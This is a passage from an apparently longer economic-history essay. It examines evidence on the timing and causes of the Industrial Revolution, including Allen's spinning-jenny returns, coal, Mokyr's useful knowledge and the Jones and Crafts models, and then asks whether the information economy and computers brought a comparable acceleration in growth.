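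| | 1700–50 | 1750–1800 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of years with growth | 52% | 54% |
| Average change in growing years | +2.85% | +2.47% |
| Average change in shrinking years | −2.78% | −1.98% |
| Contribution of growing, points a year | 1.48 | 1.34 |
| Contribution of shrinking, points a year | −1.33 | −0.91 |
| Long-run growth, per cent a year | 0.15 | 0.43 |

The pattern also holds for the eighteen countries. Between 1820–70 and 1950–2008, the share of years in which their income per person fell dropped from about a third to an eighth, and the falls became much smaller. Average growth in years when income rose also declined, from 3.88 to 3.06 per cent. Broadberry and Wallis attribute 79 per cent of the improvement in long-run growth to less shrinking. Frequent shrinking has remained a problem for poor countries. Between 1950 and 2011, the poorest group grew about as fast as the richest in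 years when income rose, but it shrank in 37 per cent of years, against 16 per cent for the richest.

Technical progress alone doesn't seem to explain this. A steady upward trend would turn some slumps into years of slow growth, but it should also make the good years better, and in the table they got worse. The decline of farming, with its unreliable harvests, doesn't explain much either. When Broadberry and Wallis recalculated British growth in 1270–1348 using the smaller farm sector of 1841, it rose only from 0.16 to 0.18 per cent a year. They prefer a political explanation, in which better institutions made states more stable and stable states have fewer economic collapses.

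The British result depends heavily on the estimates for 1700–50, though. The 2017 working paper had much larger swings for that period, with average growth of 4.76 per cent in good years and average falls of 4.31 per cent in bad ones. On those figures, less shrinking explained more than the whole improvement between 1700–50 and 1800–70. If the revised figures for 1700–50 replace the old ones and those for 1800–70 stay the same, the contribution of growing rises by 0.37 points and that of shrinking improves by 0.28, so growing accounts for slightly more than half. Random errors in annual estimates also create false booms and slumps, and the records get better over time, so some of the apparent fall in volatility may not be real. The drop from a third to an eighth in the eighteen countries seems too large for such errors to explain.

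The safer conclusion is that sustained growth required an end to large reversals, whatever their exact effect on the growth figures. Economics Observatory, a British website on economic questions, describes the end of these reversals as the real historical anomaly and says that this worries economic historians.

### The gap between the West and Asia

China and India were still the leading manufacturing countries in the seventeenth century. Industrial growth then spread from Britain to western Europe and North America, while most of Asia didn't industrialize until the twentieth century. Historians call the resulting gap the Great Divergence, a term that Kenneth Pomeranz's 2000 book of that name made standard.

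Maddison estimates that income per person in 1820 was about 1,700 international dollars in Britain and 600 in China, a ratio of nearly three to one. By 1950 it was about 6,900 in Britain and 450 in China, or roughly fifteen to one. China had become poorer, but most of the change in the ratio came from the fourfold rise in Britain.

Historians disagree about how large the gap was before industrialisation. The California School holds that output per person in the leading parts of Europe and Asia was still similar around 1700, and that the divergence was therefore late and sudden. Vries thinks England was already clearly richer. The main evidence for this is that labourers in London and Amsterdam often earned at least twice as much as those in other European and Asian cities in the early eighteenth century.

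Goldstone objects that London wages are a poor guide to the country's income or to its advantages in industry. Manufacturers built their cotton mills in Lancashire and their ironworks in the Midlands, where labour was cheaper, and early machines cost so little that London merchants could have afforded them whatever the level of wages. This is a good argument against the view that high wages caused industrialisation, but weaker evidence that China was equally rich.

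The dispute matters more for the starting point than for the outcome. Even if Britain was already three times as rich as China in 1820, that ratio grew about fivefold over the next 130 years.

### Health, energy and political freedom

In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, Muehlhauser tried to compare the change with everything else in recorded history. He charted six measures from 1000 BC to AD 2000: life expectancy, income per person, extreme poverty, energy use, the capacity to make war (as a stand-in for technology), and the share of people living in democracies. All six bend sharply upwards soon after 1800, if the poverty measure counts the people who are not in extreme poverty.

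Average life expectancy, for example, probably stayed between 25 and 30 until industrialisation and has since risen by about 36 years. Energy use per person in the most advanced parts of both West and East rose very slowly until 1800 and then shot up. Fewer than 1 per cent of people lived in a democracy in 1800. By contrast, the Black Death killed nearly a tenth of the world's population and left no lasting bend in any of the charts. Muehlhauser thinks the only plausible rival is the adoption of farming, for which there are too few data to compare.

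The agreement between the six charts is less impressive than it looks. For life expectancy and poverty, he drew the pre-industrial line to represent what historians generally believe, and his data on democracy start in 1800, with zero filled in for all earlier years, so those three charts could hardly have bent at any other time. His income figures are De Long's, which have a flat early stretch built in and include the extra factor of four. World income per person rises about 33-fold between 1800 and 2000 with that factor and about eightfold without it.

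A blog reply, *How Sharp a Turn Did Humans Take in the Industrial Revolution?*, raised a different problem. On an ordinary chart, steady percentage growth looks flat for a long time and then seems to explode, so the apparent bend may come more from the chart's scale than from any historical change.

This is a fair warning, but steady growth can't produce these numbers. In Muehlhauser's data, world income per person stayed between about 90 and 200 dollars from ancient times to 1800. Even if it had risen from the bottom of that range to the top over 2,800 years, it would have grown only 0.03 per cent a year. Growth was about 1.6 per cent a year between 1850 and 1900 and 2.3 per cent in the twentieth century. The ancient figures would have to be wrong by an enormous factor to remove the acceleration.

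Muehlhauser also admits that he assumes, without showing, that the Industrial Revolution caused the other changes. The increases in income and energy use follow fairly directly from machines and coal. Democracy and much of the gain in life expectancy came later and also had other causes, so they are better evidence of how much the world changed than of what industry alone did.

### The case for continuity

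Some historians think this account overstates the importance of the late eighteenth century. In *Was the British Industrial Revolution a Conjuncture in Global Economic History?*, the economic historian Patrick O'Brien describes a two-stage process, most of which happened before the famous machines mattered. In the first stage, which took centuries, productive farms, accessible coal and a powerful navy made faster growth possible in Britain. Technology became the main source of growth only in the second stage, after the Seven Years' War ended in 1763.

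His evidence for the first stage is strong. England's population doubled between 1600 and 1800, while the share living in towns of at least 5,000 people rose from 6 to 24 per cent. Coal use per person had already multiplied by six between 1560 and 1800. O'Brien estimates how much land this saved:

1. English households and firms burned about 15 million tons of coal a year in the early nineteenth century, against 3 million in the rest of Europe.
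2. A ton of coal gives as much energy as two tons of wood.
3. An acre of woodland supplies about two tons of dry wood a year.
4. Replacing the coal would therefore have taken about 15 million acres, equal to 88 per cent of Britain's arable land.

O'Brien also finds the second stage unimpressive. New technology stayed within a few industries for decades, and British owners of capital invested less than those in countries that industrialised later. Output per worker rose by 87 per cent in the century after the Seven Years' War, while real wages rose by only 45 per cent. The knowledge behind the machines came from across Europe and Asia, so he sees no British miracle for other countries to copy, and he calls the whole episode early "but not particularly remarkable".

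Nearly all of O'Brien's history is compatible with a turning point in the long-run path of the world economy. He accepts that earlier spurts of growth ended in disasters, wars or Malthusian checks, and that Britain was the first country to escape diminishing returns. He disputes that the change was sudden and especially British.

Gradual causes can also abruptly change the long-run outcome. In the valley economy, each 1 per cent increase in the number of workers lowers the wage by about 0.5 per cent. Suppose the population can't grow by more than 1 per cent a year, however well people eat.

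- If better methods raise yields by 0.4 per cent a year, population growth eventually settles at 0.8 per cent and cancels the whole gain. Wages stay flat.
- If better methods raise yields by 0.6 per cent a year, population growth reaches its limit of 1 per cent and cancels only 0.5 points. Wages rise by 0.1 per cent a year for as long as the improvements continue.

Nobody in the valley would notice technical progress speeding up from 0.4 to 0.6 per cent, but wages that never rose for long at the lower rate would keep rising at the higher one. Britain's escape was more complicated because coal also made land less important. Still, a slow approach to such a threshold would look much like the history O'Brien describes.

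### What people could see at the time

Despite these objections, the onset can still be treated as a turning point because of how much faster growth raised incomes over a century, though the effect was far too small to see in a decade. The rise in British growth from 0.15 to 0.43 per cent a year added less than 3 per cent to income per person over ten years, about as much as income often gained or lost in a single year. Over a century, income rises by 16 per cent if it grows at 0.15 per cent a year, but nearly triples at the rate of about 1 per cent that Crafts and Mills found after 1822.

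Leading economists of the period expected growth to stop. Adam Smith argued in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that a country could eventually become as rich as its soil, climate and position allowed, and that wages and profits would then both be low. He thought China's economy had stopped growing long ago and Holland's was approaching its limit.

David Ricardo gave a more exact mechanism in 1817. As population grows, farmers have to use worse land, so food costs more. Employers must then pay higher money wages, which reduces profits until nobody has a reason to invest. Ricardo knew that machinery and better farming could interrupt this process, but he thought the relief would be temporary. He published four decades after Watt's improved steam engine went into use, and the record of every earlier boom supported his view.

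## Why did it happen then, and could it have come at another time?

Smith and Ricardo did not foresee the growth that followed them, and whether anyone could have done better depends on what caused it. If the Industrial Revolution grew out of a process already under way, such as rising wages or accumulating knowledge, an observer with good data might have predicted it. If it depended on one inventor or one political accident, its date is little help in predicting when a comparable change might happen again. Historians have proposed dozens of causes. Wages, coal, scientific knowledge and political institutions get the most attention, and some of these would have been much more useful for prediction than others.

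### High wages and the spinning jenny

Replacing workers with machines saves the most money where labour is expensive and equipment is cheap. Allen (2007), in *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, argues that this is why Britain mechanised first. He calculated the ratio of a building labourer's wage to the yearly cost of owning equipment, which is the equipment's price multiplied by the sum of the interest and depreciation rates. England and France had similar ratios at the end of the Middle Ages. After 1600 the ratio rose in England and fell in France, and by the eighteenth century the English ratio was up to two and a half times the French one.

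Allen tested the argument on the spinning jenny, a hand-operated machine that turned many spindles from a single wheel. Women who spun at home for piece-rate pay could buy a small one with 24 spindles. He asked what yearly return, r, they would earn on the purchase if the jenny lasted ten years:

price of jenny = sum over years t = 1 to 10 of (wages saved − upkeep) / (1 + r)^t

In his central case, a woman spins for 40 per cent of a full day on 250 days a year, which comes to 100 full days. The jenny triples her output per hour, so she can make the same yarn in 33 days and saves 67. (A shilling was 12 pence, and a livre was 20 sous.)

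| | England | France |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a jenny | 70 shillings | 140 livres |
| Spinner's daily wage | 6.25 pence | 9 sous |
| Price in days' wages | 134 | 311 |
| Wages saved per year | 34.7 shillings | 30 livres |
| Upkeep per year | 7 shillings | 14 livres |
| Net saving per year | 27.7 shillings | 16 livres |
| Yearly return | 38% | 2.5% |

Other investments paid about 15 per cent, so the spinning jenny was worth buying in England but not in France. Allen calculated a return of −5.2 per cent for India, although he had to estimate the machine's price there. The jenny's spread fits these returns. Britain had about 20,000 jennies in 1788, while France had about 900 in 1790, nearly all of them in state-aided factories. French producers knew about the jenny, since the government's inspector of manufactures had obtained one from Lancashire in 1771 and promoted it.

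Several of Allen's inputs are guesses. He found no price for a small jenny, so he halved the price of a large one, and he took the upkeep costs from a similar machine used in Indian villages in the 1950s. When he varied the productivity gain and the hours worked, the English return ranged from 12 to 59 per cent, and the French return reached 15 per cent in only one of nine cases.

Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese (2011), in *Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution*, found a more serious problem. Allen assumes that a woman who buys a jenny makes the same amount of yarn as before in fewer hours. Once they dropped this assumption, the jenny was profitable in France too. In Allen's central case, a French spinner who kept working 100 days a year and sold three times as much yarn at the old piece rate would earn a return of about 54 per cent on her jenny. Piece rates would have fallen as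 more people bought jennies, but the first buyers should still have done well. If so, relative wages can't be the only reason so few French spinners bought one.

Others doubt the wage data. In *Unreal wages?*, Humphries and Weisdorf (2018) object to the usual practice of multiplying daily wages by 250 to get yearly incomes. They collected 6,800 payments to English men hired by the year and inferred that the working year grew from under 150 days in the medieval period to well over 300 during the Industrial Revolution. In their series, incomes start rising in the late sixteenth century rather than after 1800.

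This weakens Allen's argument less than one might expect, because someone deciding whether to buy a machine cares about the cost of a day's work, not yearly income. A longer working year does make the machine more useful, but the gap between the countries remains large. With 300 working days instead of 250, the jenny's return rises to about 49 per cent in England and 9 per cent in France. The level of spinners' pay matters more. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider later found that English hand spinners were badly paid and that their wages hardly rose before the jenny appeared. If an English spinner earned only 4 pence a day, the jenny's return there would be about 17 per cent, barely better than other investments.

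If Allen is right, an observer who followed wages and interest rates after 1600 could have guessed that labour-saving machines would be profitable in England first, but guessing the decade would have been much harder. James Hargreaves, who invented the spinning jenny in the 1760s, was an illiterate weaver who used no new science. He needed about three years and, by Allen's estimate, no more than £500. Allen thinks nobody invented it earlier mainly because the British cotton industry had been too small for the invention to be worth much. Similarly, he argues that the Dutch, despite their high wages, didn't invent it because they had no cotton industry.

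### Coal

History Today's *The Industrial Revolution* describes cheap energy as the other half of Allen's case, but calls the whole picture too simple. The historian Tony Wrigley gave coal a larger role. He used the term "organic economy" for an economy that gets nearly all its energy from the land. Coal removed the limit that land placed on heat, and the steam engine then removed the limit on mechanical work, which had mostly depended on muscles and therefore on food and fodder.

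The steam engine looks more like the result of a process than an accident. As London's population more than doubled in the seventeenth century, firewood became expensive, so Londoners burned coal shipped from Newcastle. Miners dug deeper to meet the demand, and their pits flooded. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 pumped the water out. It burned so much fuel that it was profitable mainly at coal mines, where fuel was almost free, but engineers could improve it there until it was efficient enough to use elsewhere.

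An obvious objection to the coal explanation is that coal had been in the ground for some 300 million years, and that Belgium, Germany and China had plenty of it too. Alan Fernihough and Kevin O'Rourke tested coal's importance by comparing the growth of European cities at different distances from coalfields. People might have looked harder for coal near growing cities, so the researchers also used the location of Carboniferous rocks, which no city could have influenced. They found that being near coal had a strong effect on city size from 1800 onwards, and estimate that it explains at least 60 per cent of the growth of European city populations between 1750 and 1900.

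This is good evidence that coal influenced where industry grew, although some of those cities may have grown by attracting people from elsewhere, without adding to Europe's total. It is weaker evidence about why industry grew when it did. The same coalfields were there in 1600, so something else had to change before living near them became such an advantage. Someone who followed coal output before 1712 could have predicted deeper mines and more demand for pumps, but not how soon an inventor would build a good one.

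### Useful knowledge

Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, thinks the Industrial Revolution happened when it did because of a change in what people knew. Earlier craftsmen often knew that a method worked without knowing why, so they had trouble improving it or applying it to something else. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, Europeans began to test claims about nature systematically and to publish descriptions of how trades worked. Scientists and craftsmen also learned from each other through scientific societies, encyclopaedias and letters. Mokyr calls this movement the Industrial Enlightenment.

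Newcomen's engine is probably the best example. It used the weight of the atmosphere to push a piston down into a partial vacuum. Experimenters in Italy and Germany demonstrated atmospheric pressure only in the middle of the seventeenth century, so an inventor in 1500 would have had little reason to try this. Mokyr's account also explains why growth continued after 1800 instead of fading as the earlier booms in Song China and Holland had, since people who understand why a technique works can keep improving it.

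The jenny doesn't fit this account. Allen points out that Hargreaves had no contact with learned society and that his backer, Robert Peel, was a small farmer and cloth merchant. The Industrial Enlightenment was also at least as strong in France, where Denis Diderot and Jean d'Alembert published the most famous encyclopaedia of the age. Mokyr answers that Britain had more skilled mechanics who could turn ideas into working machines. That seems plausible, but it makes the explanation depend on craft skills as well as science.

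If Mokyr is right, the growth of knowledge determines how early some inventions can appear. An observer might therefore have ruled out steam power arriving before about 1650. But knowledge can go unused for a very long time. A hemp-spinning machine invented in China in the thirteenth century, for example, later fell out of use.

### The settlement of 1688

In 1688 William of Orange invaded England at the invitation of leading politicians, and Parliament then gave him and his wife Mary the throne in place of James II. From then on, the Crown could not easily raise taxes or break its promises to lenders without Parliament's consent. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that this made property safer and so encouraged people to invest and innovate. Their best evidence is that the government could borrow far more after 1688, and at lower interest rates within a few decades.

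The main objection to crediting the settlement of 1688 with England's growth is that growth started too early. Productivity began to rise around 1600, according to the estimates of Bouscasse and colleagues. Humphries and Weisdorf think their income series supports North and Weingast, but it also starts rising about a century before 1688, so at best it shows that the settlement helped growth continue. They acknowledge that economic historians have doubted whether the markets for capital, land or labour show any benefit from the settlement. O'Brien traces the English system of landownership back centuries further and attributes it less to good law than to conquest and the seizure of church and common land.

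Hargreaves's property was not very secure either. Mobs destroyed his jennies more than once, and he could not enforce his patent because he had sold some jennies before applying for it.

Of the four explanations, this one would make the date hardest to predict. A storm drove William's fleet back to port on its first attempt, and James might have won if he had fought. If industrialisation depended on the invasion succeeding, it could easily have come much later, or not at all.

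### Could slow growth have led to a take-off by itself?

Some economists model the world as a single economy, leaving aside why Britain was first. They ask whether slow growth in population and ideas would eventually have produced an industrial revolution somewhere.

In the model of Oded Galor and David Weil, a larger population produces faster technical progress, which makes education more valuable. Parents respond by having fewer children and educating them better, so population growth no longer cancels the gains in income. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, considers this perhaps the most comprehensive theory of its kind. The take-off follows from the starting conditions, without a lucky event. But English birth rates began their long fall only in the 1870s, which suggests that the education mechanism explains the later stages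 of growth better than the start in the 1760s. Roodman also describes a model by Gary Becker, Kevin Murphy and Robert Tamura in which luck helps determine whether an economy settles at a low or a high income.

Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, tried to put numbers on the process. His model has two main equations:

output = A × (workers making goods)^(2/3) × land^(1/3)

new ideas = δ × (people looking for ideas)^(3/4) × A^(1/2)

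Here A is the stock of ideas, δ is a constant, and the amount of land is fixed. Doubling the number of people looking for ideas yields only 68 per cent more ideas, because some people discover the same thing. Existing ideas make new ones easier to find. Death rates fall as people get richer, while birth rates rise at first and then fall.

A larger population has two opposite effects on income per person. In the long run, each 1 per cent increase in population raises the stock of ideas by 0.75 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.5 per cent, but crowding on the land lowers output per person by about 0.33 per cent. Income per person therefore rises by about 1.17 per cent. If the net effect were zero or negative, technology and population could still grow forever, but income per person would never take off.

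Even with a positive net effect, the take-off can take a very long time. In the simulation, the 3.34 million people alive in 25,000 BC needed several hundred years to produce one new idea, and population growth easily offset any gain in income per person. As the population grew, ideas came faster. In the fitted model, population can't grow by more than about 2 per cent a year, so it eventually couldn't keep up with the flow of ideas, and incomes rose.

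The model also needs a value for the share of output that goes to inventors, which Jones uses as a rough measure of property rights, patents, prizes and patronage. In the model, this share equals the share of workers who look for ideas. He tried several versions:

- **A constant share of 0.5 per cent.** Incomes are nearly flat for thousands of years and then take off at about the right time. Jones chose constants that fit the broad historical pattern, though, so this isn't an independent prediction of the date.
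- **A share that changes over time.** He picked the values that make the simulated population match the historical estimates, and he added temporary falls in productivity for periods when population stalled. The number of new ideas per year then rises about 110,000-fold between the earliest period and the twentieth century. More people account for a factor of 108, earlier ideas for a factor of 4, and the larger share for a factor of 245.
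- **No increase in the twentieth century.** If the share stays at its nineteenth-century value of 0.4 per cent instead of rising to 5 per cent, the take-off comes more than 300 years later.
- **A stronger effect of existing ideas.** If the exponent on A is close to 1 instead of 1/2, inventors must have received as much as 5 per cent of output around 5000 BC. Jones found this implausible and kept the lower value.

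He concluded that some industrial revolution was inevitable for the values he used in his simulation, but that it need not have come when it did. A delay of 300 years is only about 1 per cent of the 27,000 years he simulated, though it would have left everyone alive today in a much poorer world.

Jones's figure of 300 years is uncertain. He inferred the share of output that went to inventors from population figures that are largely guesswork before 1500, and he assumed the value of 5 per cent for the twentieth century. In the published version, *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (2001), he called the growth of this share "arguably" the most important factor, a qualification missing from the draft. The experiment also delays the worldwide rise in living standards during the twentieth century, which is a different event from the mechanisation of British cotton.

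Even the fitted model gets important dates wrong. It has growth in consumption per person peaking around 2125, whereas growth in actual world income per person peaked in the 1960s. Since it misses by more than a century even though the outcomes were known when it was fitted, it can't be a precise forecasting tool.

### Could Britain have been first by chance?

Crafts (1975, revised 1977) argued in *Industrial Revolution in England and France* that comparing England with France cannot show why England was first. Estimating how much each condition brings an industrial revolution forward, while allowing for chance, would require many cases, and there was only one first industrial revolution. With a single case and many possible causes, we cannot tell whether English farming or English science helped, or whether some of England's supposed advantages slowed its industrialization.

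Crafts compared the problem to a football match. In the 1932–33 FA Cup, Walsall, a third-division club, beat Arsenal 2–0, but the result didn't mean Walsall had the better team. Likewise, England could have been first to industrialize even if France had the better chance beforehand.

He thought invention was a search with an uncertain result. British ironmasters wanted from the 1730s to make wrought iron with coal instead of charcoal, and they spent a great deal of money on the problem but took about half a century to solve it. The sociologist Robert Merton had shown that several people often make the same discovery independently, which suggests that discoveries become likely once the necessary knowledge exists. But Merton also found discoveries that people could have made generations or even centuries earlier.

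We may be able to predict that a search like this will succeed without being able to predict who will succeed first. Suppose, for example, that British inventors have a 2 per cent chance each year of making the decisive invention, and French inventors have a 1.5 per cent chance.

- The chance that one of them succeeds within 100 years is about 97 per cent.
- The typical wait is about 20 years, but there is a one in ten chance that it lasts more than 65.
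- France wins about 43 per cent of the time.

The effects of early luck can also grow over time. Crafts pointed out that the first decisive invention may make later ones much more likely, so Britain's clear lead in 1790 doesn't prove that it was ahead in 1740.

He had some evidence that the race was close. By Rostow's figures, income per person grew by 29 per cent in Britain and 27 per cent in France between 1700 and 1780. France granted more patents in the first half of the eighteenth century, and French inventors came very close to building something like the jenny at least twice, in the 1740s and 1750s. This is a problem for Allen's argument that there was no point in inventing the jenny in France.

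By Rostow's figures, Britain had about a third of France's population in 1700 but more foreign trade, so it traded roughly four times as much per person. Crafts didn't stress this difference, but it means the two economies were not very similar, though they may have been growing at similar rates.

Crafts's argument is most convincing if one or two cotton-spinning inventions started the Industrial Revolution. It is less convincing if British inventors were succeeding in many industries, because a long run of successes is harder to put down to luck. Abraham Darby smelted iron with coke in 1709 and Newcomen built his steam engine in 1712, both some fifty years before the spinning jenny. Researchers can also test causes without a second Industrial Revolution by comparing places within Europe, as Fernihough and O'Rourke did with many cities.

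Chance may have determined the exact date. The economist Chris Blattman has suggested that a gap of 50, 100 or 200 years is small in the history of technology, and that China might have industrialised first if a falling tree had killed the inventor of the steam engine.

### What could someone have forecast in 1700?

In 1700, an observer using Allen's reasoning could have seen that English wages were rising relative to the cost of equipment while French wages were falling. That would have been a reason to expect labour-saving machines in England. Wrigley's energy figures would also have favoured England, because coal already supplied about half the energy used in England and Wales. Neither set of figures would have given a reason to expect the change in the 1760s in particular. An observer who expected the settlement of 1688 to lead to industrialisation would have had only 12 years of evidence,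 much of it from wartime.

Someone with Jones's model would have expected a take-off eventually, but to predict its date they would have had to guess how well later societies would reward inventors. Jones calculates that assuming a reward of 0.4 per cent instead of 5 per cent for the twentieth century moves the date by more than 300 years.

Crafts suggested that in 1700 the chance of the decisive inventions happening somewhere before 1800 might have been close to 100 per cent, although he would not have been confident that they would happen in England. He gave no calculation for that figure, and it is probably too high. In 1700 the Dutch economy had just stopped growing after a long boom, and the engine that would pump water out of Britain's mines did not yet exist.

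Jones and Crafts disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Both allow that an industrial revolution could be very likely in the long run while its exact date was uncertain, and they differ mainly on how wide the range of possible dates was. Crafts also explicitly separated the question of why it happened in the eighteenth century from why it happened in England. A reasonable forecast in 1700 would have been a take-off at some point in the next few centuries, more likely in north-western Europe than elsewhere, with a real chance that the growth already under way would fade as Holland's had.

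## Was the shift to an information economy a transition of the same kind?

A forecaster in 1700 had only one earlier transition to study, the adoption of farming. Forecasters today also have the Industrial Revolution and perhaps the rise of information work, which had overtaken industry in American employment by 1960. Information work is the most recent case and by far the best documented, so it matters whether it counts as a transition of the same kind. The people who first described the information economy measured spending and jobs, which showed an enormous change, but the change looks much smaller in the growth figures.

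### Who counts as an information worker?

Machlup (1962), in *The Production and Distribution of Knowledge in the United States*, made an early attempt to measure all of this activity. He defined "producing knowledge" as putting knowledge into anyone's mind, whether or not it was new to the world, so his total includes television and telephone calls as well as laboratories. By this definition, Americans spent 136 billion dollars on knowledge in 1958. Education accounted for 44 per cent, communication media for 28 per cent, and research and development for only 8 per cent.

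Machlup's best-known result is that knowledge production came to almost 29 per cent of gross national product (GNP), a measure similar to GDP. Two of his choices raise this figure. He counted the wages that older students gave up by staying in education as spending on knowledge, and also added them to GNP. He also included things that organisations used up in producing something else, such as office stationery, although GNP leaves these out. Without them, the figure falls to about 23 per cent.

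Machlup then counted jobs and found that knowledge-producing occupations grew from 10.7 per cent of the labour force in 1900 to 31.6 per cent in 1959. Clerical workers alone grew from 3 to 14 per cent. He counted a job as knowledge-producing if its product was a message of some kind, regardless of how much the worker knew, so he included mail clerks but not dentists. He also included half of all physicians, assuming that half of their work was diagnosis and advice. He admitted that a narrower definition might have been better.

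Factory foremen show how the count depends on such rules. Machlup counted them as manual workers, except in the printing trades. Jonscher, in *Information Technology and the United States Economy*, calls the foreman's occupation "ambiguous", because foremen do some of their subordinates' work but spend much of their time supervising and keeping records. Suppose a factory employs 70 machine operators, 10 foremen and 20 office staff. Information workers make up 20 per cent of its workforce if the foremen count as production workers, 30 per cent if they count as information workers, and 25 per cent if we split them evenly, as Machlup split the physicians.

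Jonscher thinks researchers can confidently classify about 95 per cent of workers, so ambiguous jobs can't have created the upward trend in information workers' share of the labour force. The size of that share is less certain. Beniger put it at 42 per cent in the United States in 1960, about ten percentage points above Machlup's estimate for 1959.

The most influential count came from Porat (1977), in *The Information Economy*, a study for the US Department of Commerce. He defined information as data that someone has organised and communicated. He separated firms that sell information, such as publishers, from information work that other organisations do for themselves, such as payroll at a steelworks. Godin's (2008) history of the concept, also titled *The Information Economy*, gives the main results. Firms selling information produced 25.1 per cent of national income in 1967, up from about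 18 per cent in 1929. In-house information work added another 21 per cent, for a total of 46 per cent. Information workers earned 53 per cent of all labour income, and their share of the workforce had risen from under 10 per cent in 1860 to over 40 per cent in 1970.

Apte and Nath (2007), in *Size, structure and growth of the US information economy*, updated the total to 56 per cent of GNP for 1992 and 63 per cent for 1997. A narrower count by the National Science Foundation, reported by SSTI, includes only commercial industries that use knowledge or technology intensively, which produced nearly a quarter of American GDP in 2012. The information economy therefore makes up between about a quarter and well over half of American output, depending on the definition.

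The sociologist Daniel Bell, who popularised the term "post-industrial society" in a 1973 book, agreed that workers were moving from factories into services and the professions. But in *Welcome to the post-industrial society*, he argues that the main difference from industrial society is that innovation comes increasingly from codified theoretical knowledge rather than from "random" inventions. Hargreaves built the spinning jenny without any science, whereas the inventors of the transistor relied on solid-state physics. People were also getting more formal education. Estimates from Bell's tables in *Postindustrial Society* put the share of Americans aged 20 to 24 who were studying for degrees at 4 per cent in 1900 and 34 per cent in 1960.

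Bell could be right about all this even if the economy grew no faster. Theoretical knowledge might have become necessary because the inventions that an illiterate weaver could make had mostly been made. (Persistent growth at the old rate would then be an achievement, but it wouldn't be an acceleration.)

### Why there were so many clerks

Jonscher divided the American economy into information and production workers and traced who used the output of each. He found that 86 per cent of the output of information services and technology in 1983 went into managing and organising the production and delivery of goods and other services. Households bought only the other 14 per cent, which suggests that demand for newspapers, films and education was not the main reason information work grew.

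Production had also come to need more of such work. For every dollar spent on production labour, the economy used $1.21 of information services in 1960 and $1.60 in 1983. On this evidence, much of the information economy consisted of administering the industrial one. Porat's figures also support this, since nearly half of the information output he counted was used within the organisation that produced it.

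The shift from factories to offices was rather different from the shift out of farming. Coal and machines removed a limit that land had placed on output. More clerks may have allowed firms to run larger and more complicated operations, but they also cost money, and a rising share of spending going to administration doesn't show that output was growing faster.

A sector's rising share of spending can even be a sign of slow progress. The economist William Baumol pointed out in the 1960s that some services are hard to make more productive. Suppose a factory worker produces twice as many goods per hour as 30 years ago, while a teacher still teaches 30 pupils at a time. Schools have to raise pay to keep their teachers, so a lesson becomes more expensive relative to goods, and education takes a larger share of spending even if nobody gets more of it. This problem especially affects Machlup's estimates,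 because education was his largest category and he measured its growth in money without correcting for the rise in education prices.

### Growth per person stayed on its old path

The United States is the natural place to look for an acceleration in growth because it has been at or near the technological frontier for more than a century, whereas countries further behind can grow quickly for a while by copying. According to Roodman, American income per person has grown by an average of 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, doubling about every 41 years.

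In the middle of the twentieth century growth was somewhat faster than that, and then it slowed. According to figures Charles Jones published in 2016, income per person grew by about 2.5 per cent a year between 1950 and 1973 and 1.9 per cent between 1973 and 2007. Growth would have slowed more if women had not moved into paid work in large numbers, which raised output per person without raising output per hour worked. Over roughly the same period, from 1967 to 1992, the information economy's share of GNP rose by ten percentage points on Porat's definition.

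Crafts and Mills estimate that British trend growth rose nearly fourfold in the 1820s. The shift to an information economy brought no comparable acceleration in the United States. A proportionally equal rise would have taken US growth per person from 1.7 to about 6.5 per cent a year, and income would have doubled every 11 years.

Roodman notes that economists have no simple theory of why growth per person at the frontier has been nearly constant for 200 years. One candidate is steady population growth, which would supply a steadily growing number of inventors, but American population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s. With growth per person nearly constant, total output therefore grew much more slowly at the end of the period than at the start. Roodman thinks the steady period could prove temporary, and Thomas Philippon has argued that productivity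 grows by fixed amounts rather than fixed percentages. The 200-year average is good evidence that the information economy brought no acceleration, but it is weaker evidence that growth can't accelerate in future.

### Computers and the productivity figures

In a 1987 book review, the growth theorist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this the Solow paradox. In Jonscher's data, the American information sector's yearly use of information technology rose from $45 billion in 1960 to $170 billion in 1983, adjusted for inflation. Yet output per hour was growing only about half as fast as it had in the decades after the Second World War.

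The economist Chad Syverson gave the following averages in 2017.

| Period | Growth of US output per hour, per cent a year |
|---|---|
| 1947–73 | 2.7 |
| 1974–94 | 1.5 |
| 1995–2004 | 2.8 |
| 2005–15 | 1.3 |

The paradox arose partly because computers were still a small part of the country's equipment. If computers generate 1 per cent of all income and their stock grows by 20 per cent a year, they add only 0.2 percentage points to growth, compared with 0.8 points if they generate 4 per cent.

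That is roughly how the revival after 1995 began. Prices of information technology started falling faster, and firms bought much more of it. *Information Technology and the U.S. Economy* estimates that the larger contribution of capital raised growth by nearly a percentage point. The industries that produced information technology also improved quickly, with value added per worker rising by 10.4 per cent a year between 1990 and 1997, compared with 0.5 per cent elsewhere. After 2000, heavy users such as retailers and wholesalers made large gains too.

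Many people thought the change would last. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Digital Economy 2000* (2000) reported that productivity growth had doubled and that the economic expansion showed no signs of slowing. A National Academies report took as its premise that the "New Economy" was a long-term shift in productivity.

But productivity growth fell back after about 2004. The financial crisis of 2008 came too late to have started the slowdown. Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, describes the early end of the boom as disappointing and asks whether information technology gave only ten years of faster productivity growth. Ten years of growth at 2.8 per cent instead of 1.5 per cent would leave output per hour about 14 per cent higher. That gain is worth trillions of dollars over time, but even at its best the computer boom only brought growth back to its post-war rate.

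### Could GDP have missed the gains?

GDP includes a good at the price people pay for it, so a free good adds little or nothing directly. When phones replaced film and printed maps, spending on those goods disappeared from GDP, although people took more photographs and got lost less often. If the uncounted benefits are large enough, the slowdown after 2004 might be entirely a measurement error.

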